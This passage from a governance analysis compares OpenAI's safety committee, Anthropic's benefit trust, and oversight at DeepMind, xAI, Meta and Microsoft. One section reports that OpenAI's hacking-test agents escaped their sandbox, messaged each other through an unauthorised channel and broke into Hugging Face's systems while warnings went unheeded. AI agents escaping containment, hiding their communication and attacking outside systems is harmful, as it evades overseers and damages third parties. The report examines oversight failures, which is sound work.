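The best evidence that the SSC does more than approve management's plans is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or data had also delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that nobody had pushed back.

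This is encouraging, because a committee that never delayed anything would look like a rubber stamp. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, does not include the names of the models, the length of the delays or the committee's findings. Some or all of the delays could date from before the reorganisation, because the committee has had the authority to delay releases since 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

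In late summer and autumn 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not appear to have said whether its Safety and Security Committee required any of these steps. The committee may have insisted on them, approved them or only been told about them.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Dates for the later events come from Not For Private Gain and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

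| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents started to exchange messages through an unauthorised channel | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing | OpenAI staff, at an unknown level |
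| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detected the activity, told Hugging Face and made a public statement | OpenAI's security team, then its leaders and the SSC |

The committee's role after the attack is fairly clear. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the SSC on strict new controls, which were slowing its research. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also promised to discuss the completed review with the SSC and with its internal Safety Advisory Group.

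Much less is known about the committee's role before the attack. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, but in September Not For Private Gain still could not tell whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes. It is also unclear whether the committee had approved tests in which OpenAI deliberately weakened the models' usual refusal to help with hacking.

The SSC made a serious mistake if it knew about the warnings and let the tests continue. If nobody told it, the fault lies in how OpenAI reports problems to its directors. The second explanation seems more likely, because on-call staff and engineers made the known decisions, and part-time directors would rarely hear about an alarm that staff had judged harmless. But a committee that oversees safety processes is also responsible for making sure serious warnings reach it.

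The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The SSC could have prevented it only by setting rules for internal testing in advance, or by learning of the June 27 alarm and ordering a stop.

The SSC's part in the review also creates a difficulty, because its own oversight may have been among the things that failed. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says they studied the models' behaviour, so their work does not establish what the directors knew.

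Some of the people best placed to warn the committee have since lost their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and two other bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three said they had followed the company's norms, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is only their side of a dispute, but the SSC has reason to look into it because it has few other ways to learn what managers leave out.

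### Outside assessments and the missing annual report

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's conduct with 20 commitments the company had made to the two states. Not For Private Gain campaigns for stronger nonprofit control, so OpenAI could fairly regard it as an opponent, but its ratings were cautious. It found OpenAI compliant on five commitments and presumed compliance on eight others, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the independence of directors and the support OpenAI owes the Foundation.

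The complaint about support is the most persuasive of the three. As of September, the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no known staff to help it oversee OpenAI Group, and it had not appointed a chief executive. At Musk's trial, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his words may not describe how he sees the SSC, but they are still an odd description of an organisation that can halt the company's releases.

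*OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement with the states, is harsher, concluding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. That goes further than the memorandum's text, which obliges OpenAI Group to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs and does not mention staff for the committee.

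OpenAI does not appear to have answered either assessment point by point. It disputes one charge in the Report Card, that it dissolved its Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). On governance more generally, OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the structure itself and to Christiano's appointment, which the Foundation presented as building on its commitments to the attorneys general.

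OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the annual mission report that the memorandum requires. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain when the SSC had used its powers, how the committee learned of safety incidents, what staff and money it had, and how the shared directors handled their conflicting duties. It also asked for confirmation that the Foundation's powers would survive a sale of shares to the public.

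No such report had become public by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no exact date for it. If the year runs from the reorganisation on October 28, 2025, the report is more than five weeks late, but if OpenAI counts by calendar year, it has until the end of December.

A report might not answer many questions. OpenAI Group writes it, even though the Foundation is supposed to supervise the Group, and the memorandum does not require an outside audit or any information about the SSC. OpenAI could comply by describing only new products and the Foundation's grants. California's attorney general can ask for more at the quarterly meetings with executives, but the public would learn the answers only if OpenAI or the attorney general released them.

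## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting share

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, whereas Anthropic gave the job of guarding its mission to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust's five trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. But shortly before the listing, Anthropic's seven founders gave themselves a majority of the votes on most stockholder matters, so the trust's power now depends a good deal on what they will accept.

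### The 2023 design

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a business creates for people who never agreed to deal with it. The general public can't bargain with a company the way its customers and workers can. Even at a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to also answer to someone other than stockholders. It had written an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021, and reworked it before the committee was due to elect anyone.

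The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a goal and no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court for neglecting their duties. The LTBT's goal matches Anthropic's own, so its trustees must see that the company keeps the three-way balance of a public benefit corporation, but they have no instruction to put safety first.

Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else has to hold the trustees to its purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. These are odd enforcers, because the trust is meant to restrain them. Stockholders might well sue trustees for ignoring profit, but they would have little reason to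 sue them for being too easy on the company.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They receive pay for their time but no shares or profits. Their one-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly or whose colleagues find her troublesome.

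The trust's power comes from the Class T stock, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, a number that would rise to two and then three. The third seat was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust apparently gained the third seat in November 2024. The company had wanted a gradual start because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult, and because its effect on society would grow.

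The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and they can request any information they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or when the burden would far outweigh the benefit. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. It gave the example that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and not just to reach the market first.

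### The trustees and the directors they chose

The trust has five members as of December 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader, who chairs it;
- Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court;
- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis;
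- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard.

Only Shah has served since 2023. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, two of the original trustees left. The trust had three members until Bernanke's appointment in July. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, Stubbs filled the last place on October 21. The company published its prospectus five days later.

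Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the current five trustees became known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right. Bernanke is well qualified to judge how AI might affect employment, but the trustees would have to rely heavily on other people's advice to decide whether a particular model was safe.

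Anthropic credits the trust with choosing two directors, Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that Shah cited Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society. In January 2026 Kreps and Hastings were still the only examples Anthropic gave of directors the trust had chosen. The trust seems to have gone more than a year without filling every seat it could, which suggests it was in no hurry to take control. Hastings is now the lead independent director. Two other outsiders, Novartis's chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

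The ban on owning shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Hastings had 9,410 shares before the listing, according to Financial Express. They are worth about $840,000 at November's prices, which is too little to influence him because he is a billionaire.

### How stockholders could overrule the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust with the agreement of the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" and described the trust as an experiment that nobody was likely to get right the first time.

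Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who later obtained Anthropic's certificates from Delaware, argued that this might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajorities were. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach them. Even if stockholders never used the failsafe, the prospect of losing their powers might keep trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. He could see little reason for Anthropic to keep the figures secret unless they would look bad. His objection was that outsiders could not assess the trust's power, and he did not argue that it should have as much as possible.

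The certificate supplied some of the missing figures. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), changing the trust has required 85 percent of stockholders' voting power since November 2025, and previously required either 75 percent, excluding non-voting preferred stock, or majorities of both the founders and the preferred stock. These figures warrant some caution because the site uses an AI model to check its claims against the documents.

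An 85 percent voting threshold lets holders of slightly more than 15 percent of the votes protect the trust. Shortly before the listing, the seven founders each held about 3.6 percent of Anthropic's Class A stock, or roughly 25 percent in total. If votes under the earlier certificate were divided about the same way, the other stockholders together had about 75 percent and needed at least three founders to reach the threshold.

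This answers much of Stein-Perlman's worry about large investors, especially since Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. His point about deterrence still stands, but it applies to the founders instead. The trust was fairly safe as long as the founders supported it, and much less safe if most of them turned against it.

### The structure at the listing

The founders' position became far stronger in 2026. Legal 500 compared successive drafts of the prospectus and found that the first one, which Anthropic submitted confidentially, had no special share for the founders. Control rested with the trust. Anthropic added the Class F share in a later draft. By Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company had five classes of common stock:

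| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Ordinary matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon; also the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
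| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share. If they cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. The founders also hold ordinary stock that gives each of them 1.6 percent of the votes. Including the Class F share, they can together cast about 61 percent.

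The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors. Ordinary stockholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three.

Press accounts differ on the seventh board seat. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board. The Associated Press (AP), in its report on Boston 25 News, describes an exception for the seventh director, whom the trust nominates but can neither appoint nor remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expects the founders to control. The AP's account is probably right, because the prospectus states only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also found that one of the trust's seats works differently from the others.

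Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore allows a founder to help block the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board. The trust can now elect three of the seven directors on its own and needs the committee's agreement to elect a fourth. This gives it less power than Anthropic promised, although it also prevents the founders from choosing the seventh director alone.

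The Class F share is reasonable because, without it, outside investors would elect three directors after the listing, and they might care about little except the share price. Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they are probably more committed to it than the average fund manager. But the share protects the mission only from investors, while the trust was also supposed to check the company's leaders.

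The Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the stockholders' directors in a single election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he also expects that point to come well after AI has reached the stage Anthropic considers decisive. By then, the trust may have missed the decisions it was created for.

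The power to override the trust also appears to have changed hands. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how many shares each has pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most have the most votes. They may also care most about the mission, which would make them harder to recruit against the trust than ordinary investors.

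### Removing a chief executive over safety

Suppose Anthropic's tests show that a new model deceives its users, and the chief executive decides to release it anyway. The trustees conclude that he must be removed, and the founders object.

The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and added that it would remain true after the trust gained its full powers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* came to the same conclusion from the prospectus. The trustees have to work through the board:

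| Step | What has to happen | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trustees learn about the test results | Managers may not tell them, and the company can refuse some requests for information |
| 2 | The trustees agree that the chief executive should go | They may lack the expertise to reject his view of the risk |
| 3 | The three directors they elect vote to dismiss him | These directors make up their own minds, and must also consider stockholders |
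| 4 | If any of the three refuse, the trust replaces them | Finding new directors takes time and warns the founders |
| 5 | A fourth director votes for dismissal | The founders elected three of the other four, and the trust cannot replace the seventh without the nominating committee |
| 6 | The decision lasts | The founders and employees could overrule the trust, or staff could threaten to leave |

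The fifth step is the most difficult. If the founders' three directors and the seventh director support the chief executive, he wins four votes to three. The trust could propose a different seventh director, but the committee could block the choice just by withholding its consent. Stavros Gadinis similarly told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

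The result could change if directors with a personal interest abstained. Dario Amodei would be voting on his own job, and Daniela Amodei on her brother's. If both abstained, the trust's three directors would outnumber the remaining two. But Delaware law does not generally require directors to abstain on such a question, so the trustees could not count on the Amodeis doing so.

If the seventh director sides with the trust and the board dismisses the chief executive, the founders cannot remove the trust's three directors. They can replace their own three, but that would not change the outcome because all three were already on their side. Their remaining formal option is to overrule the trust, which apparently requires the employees' support.

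Employees could also threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Anthropic's suppliers might put pressure on the board too. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on cloud computing with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to a Wall Street Journal count quoted by Mowshowitz. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock around the time of the listing. Google's Class N shares carry no votes, but Google might still put pressure on the board, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a vote.

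It would be riskier for the founders to walk out themselves. The prospectus gives a vote in Founder LLC to each "continuing" founder, which suggests that founders who leave the company lose their vote. If five of the seven left, the Class F share would lapse in about 18 months, and the trust would remain in place. If only the chief executive left, the other six could split three against three, and the share would then follow the votes of the other stockholders. Public investors, whom the founders had denied any real say, could then decide the outcome.

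After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company, according to TIME. The trustees indeed cannot remove a chief executive overnight, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. The obstacles that make a reckless dismissal unlikely would also slow a justified one, and a dangerous model might be on the market before the trustees reached the fourth step.

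The trustees have milder options that the founders would find harder to block. They could replace one of their three directors with somebody more critical, or resign together and explain why. A public resignation by Bernanke and his colleagues would badly damage a listed company that markets itself on safety. The threat of resigning may give the trustees more influence than the trust's votes do, but they can carry it out only once.

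### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that bodies like the trust will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all push towards profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School accept that this can happen but argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can reward a manager for raising profits, but it cannot measure the benefit to humanity well enough to reward a guardian for increasing it. Investors cannot replace the guardians either. Nothing therefore stops guardians from acting rashly, which may cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble": harm to investors and a setback to the guardians' own cause.

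Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two agreed to an unusual division of power. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations, while a board of 11 protected the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of the board's members chose their own colleagues and successors. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. The board says that in 2008 it talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont.

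In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in territory Israel controls outside its 1967 borders, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever had objected. Critics of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the disputed territory, which left the board with no power to stop those sales. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

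Fried and Reiter read Sam Altman's dismissal the same way. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors, and all but one of the original directors left the board. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the guardians' attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it. He also argued that OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained than those in 2023, although he did not expect them to do anything drastic soon.

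This is the basis of Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". Because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss Anthropic's guardians, investors faced a smaller risk than at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI. They predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians without such a switch. They also advise regulators not to rely on voluntary guardians, because a rival without guardians would quickly take up any profitable work that a company with them gave up.

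### How far three cases can go

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that fit their description. The arrangements at two of them failed, and the third company, Anthropic, has had no open conflict so far. Even if only one in three such arrangements failed in the long run, two out of two would fail by chance one time in nine. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 21 years before it broke down, which would be long enough for a developer that expects the most dangerous period of AI to arrive within a few years.

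Fried and Reiter's count also depends on which companies they leave out. They exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, which have both investors and a controlling foundation or trust, because the missions there fit well with profit. That is reasonable for studying sharp conflicts between mission and profit. But Anthropic maintains that safety and commercial success mostly support each other, and if it is right, Novo Nordisk may be a better comparison than Ben & Jerry's in its dispute over Israel. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

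The Ben & Jerry's case can also support the opposite conclusion. The board failed to end the sales because Unilever controlled the business and could give the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's directors had complete legal control but could not keep the staff. Both missions suffered because the boards tried something they lacked the power to finish. A failsafe might have spared Unilever's investors some of their losses, but it would not have helped either board achieve its aim. Anthropic's trustees should therefore find out how much support they have before they act.

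The evidence from OpenAI is weaker for both halves of "double trouble". Investors had a terrible week after the dismissal, but within three months a share sale valued the company at $80 billion. Whether the dismissal made AI less safe depends on what OpenAI would have done under another chief executive and whether the researchers who left did more good elsewhere, and nobody can measure either.

A more basic problem is that a failsafe is triggered by an intervention's cost to stockholders, whether or not the intervention was wise. Suppose stockholders will overrule the trust over any loss above $100 billion, roughly 7 percent of Anthropic's value at its offer price. They would let the trustees' directors wrongly block a harmless product at a cost of $20 billion, but would remove the trust if those directors rightly stopped a dangerous model at a cost of $300 billion. Stockholders would suffer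 in a catastrophe too and might accept a halt that the trustees explained well, but they would be weighing a certain loss against a danger they could not see.

Fried and Reiter concede much of this. They write that the switch makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Their case for the switch is mainly a defence of investors, and it is persuasive on that point.

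They published it in May 2026, though, five months before the public prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, public investors have lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued. Those founders and employees work with the chief executive every day, and each founder owns shares worth about $21 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally stand to lose from a safety decision but would still leave each with about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

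## Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers with few or no charter commitments

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation have less power than their companies once promised, but each has a legal right to question how the business treats its mission. Most other AI developers have given nobody that right. The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to get a similar arrangement.

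### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google reportedly bought it for between $400 million and $650 million, and promised to set up an ethics board to oversee how the technology was used. Google did not publish the board's members or decisions. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had also signed a contract giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, DeepMind had an earlier and stronger promise about AGI than any in the OpenAI Charter.

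The founders also wanted a separate legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent, called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

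Alphabet's refusal is easy to understand. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders were asking their only funder to keep paying while giving up control. They also lacked the outside help that OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2025, because DeepMind had always been a private business and had no charitable assets for a public official to protect.

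### Why a subsidiary cannot bind its parent

DeepMind is a separate company with its own directors and constitution, but its parent owns all the shares. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders can dismiss a director by a simple majority and amend the constitution with three-quarters of the votes. A company can entrench a rule by making it harder to change, but shareholders can still change it if they all agree, so a sole shareholder can change it alone.

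If DeepMind's directors had resolved in 2021 never to let an army use their most capable systems, Google could have replaced them with directors who would reverse the decision. Even if Google had kept them, the resolution would have bound only DeepMind, not Google's own staff, data centres or customer contracts.

The directors' duties favour the parent too. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind states that its directors intended to promote the company's long-term success, which is the standard in section 172 of the Act. The section requires directors to pursue that success for the benefit of the shareholders, while also considering employees, the community and other interests. It makes an exception for companies with wider purposes, so DeepMind's directors could in principle have owed a duty to a public mission. But only Google could have voted to add that mission to the company's constitution,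 and it could have voted to remove it later.

As DeepMind's parent company, Google could have bound itself by signing a contract with an independent charity, or by giving the charity a special share with a veto over certain decisions, much as Anthropic gave its trust a share that elects directors. DeepMind's founders needed Google's agreement for this, and they had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company.

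### What remains at Google

Google's main public commitment is its AI Principles. It adopted them in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. The current version is more general. Google says it intends to pursue AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, use appropriate human oversight, and collaborate with others.

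The change became important to staff in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. In May, some London staff sought to form a union, partly to regain some influence, and Google declined to recognise it voluntarily. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of objecting internally. Google had not needed anyone's consent to drop the pledge, though employees could embarrass the company over it.

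In 2019 Google announced an external council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later after employees objected to some of the members. Most of its safety work now depends on internal review bodies and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions to take when a model reaches them. Google wrote in it that some of these precautions will protect the public only if other developers adopt them too.

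DeepMind has lost some of its separate identity since the talks ended. On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, in charge of daily operations. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that this moved power away from London. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, though Pichai can withdraw that autonomy at any time.

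### xAI's benefit status and its move into SpaceX

Elon Musk gave xAI the kind of legal mission that DeepMind's founders never obtained, but the company kept it for little more than a year. It was formed on March 9, 2023, according to Nevada's records (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). As a Nevada benefit corporation, xAI had to aim for "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. It also had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report on its public impact. On paper, these requirements were stricter than Delaware's law, which requires neither.

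xAI had given up the status by May 9, 2024. This was about ten weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, a coincidence that CNBC pointed out in a passage quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. Hardly anyone noticed for a year. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with benefit status, and Musk's own lawyer described it that way in court filings against OpenAI.

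The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the records and accused xAI of using its benefit status for publicity, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion. xAI never published an impact report, though it had the status for only 14 months and may have owed just one or two. Its motives are hard to establish. But the episode is good evidence that benefit status does little by itself, because xAI could drop it when its owners wanted, and the public it was meant to benefit received no effective notice.

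xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares in June, and the AI business became SpaceXAI in July, as Gizmodo (2026) noted with relief. By October it was trading as SpaceXSI, although SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) give the legal entity as SpaceXAI LLC.

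SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, describes a mission to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". AI is supposed to help by being "truth-seeking", which SpaceX defines as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true. This aim does not commit the company to taking precautions, since a truth-seeking model could still give an accurate account of how to make a weapon.

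SpaceX presents AI laws, including those of California, New York and the European Union, mainly as a financial risk. They could raise its costs, delay new systems or force it to restrict features, "including less constrained modes". It also warns that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot, Grok, carry heightened risks, such as nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. Companies write risk factors to warn investors about losing money, which partly explains the focus on financial risk. But Anthropic's prospectus also describes a public benefit that its directors must weigh against profit.

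xAI's commitments on safety are in a policy of its own, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also set a limit on dishonesty, which was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test that puts it under pressure to do so. The second limit is not demanding.

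SpaceX shareholders who think the company is neglecting safety can do little about it. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1 percent of the voting power before the listing. His Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51 percent of the board, and only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Shareholders need 3 percent of the shares, which SpaceX valued at about $53 billion, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. At a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware, shareholders with $2 million in stock can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests.

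On June 9, shortly before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to these terms. It told SpaceX that buyers of its public shares would have "little or no voice in the governance of the Company" (CII 2026). This leaves Musk free to decide whether to put safety ahead of profit.

Two lawsuits allege that xAI disregarded safety concerns raised by its staff. Devin Kim, an early employee who rose to a leadership role, says that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 after he pressed for safeguards on Grok. According to Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer*, he alleges that Musk wanted rigorous testing but that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, repeatedly rejected his requests. On December 1, 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had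 sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the business ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in either case. Both cases rely on state law, not on any promise by xAI.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft have ordinary corporate duties to their stockholders, and what they have promised about superintelligence comes mostly from essays by their executives.

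Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". He contrasted this with developers who would use the technology to automate all valuable work and have people live on the proceeds. He promised wide access to a product but did not pledge any share of the profits. On safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about new risks and careful about which models it released openly. Meta had been more specific that February in its Frontier AI Framework, under which it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

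Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares but casts about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A founder who holds all of a company's ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else with only a little over 9 percent of the company. Meta's directors could tell Zuckerberg that he was ignoring the framework, but he could replace them.

Microsoft's main statement comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who leads its work on superintelligence. In November 2025 he described a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within limits. A month later he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape human control. The promise did not depend on what rivals do, which makes it one of the clearest by any large developer, but he made it in an interview. Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling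 stockholder, so its investors could replace a board that gave up too much profit for safety or one that took too many risks.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were also among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This commitment is as strong as the pledges to pause that OpenAI and Anthropic once made. But each company sets its own level, and the British and South Korean governments, which organised the agreement, created no means of enforcing it.

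### Younger companies

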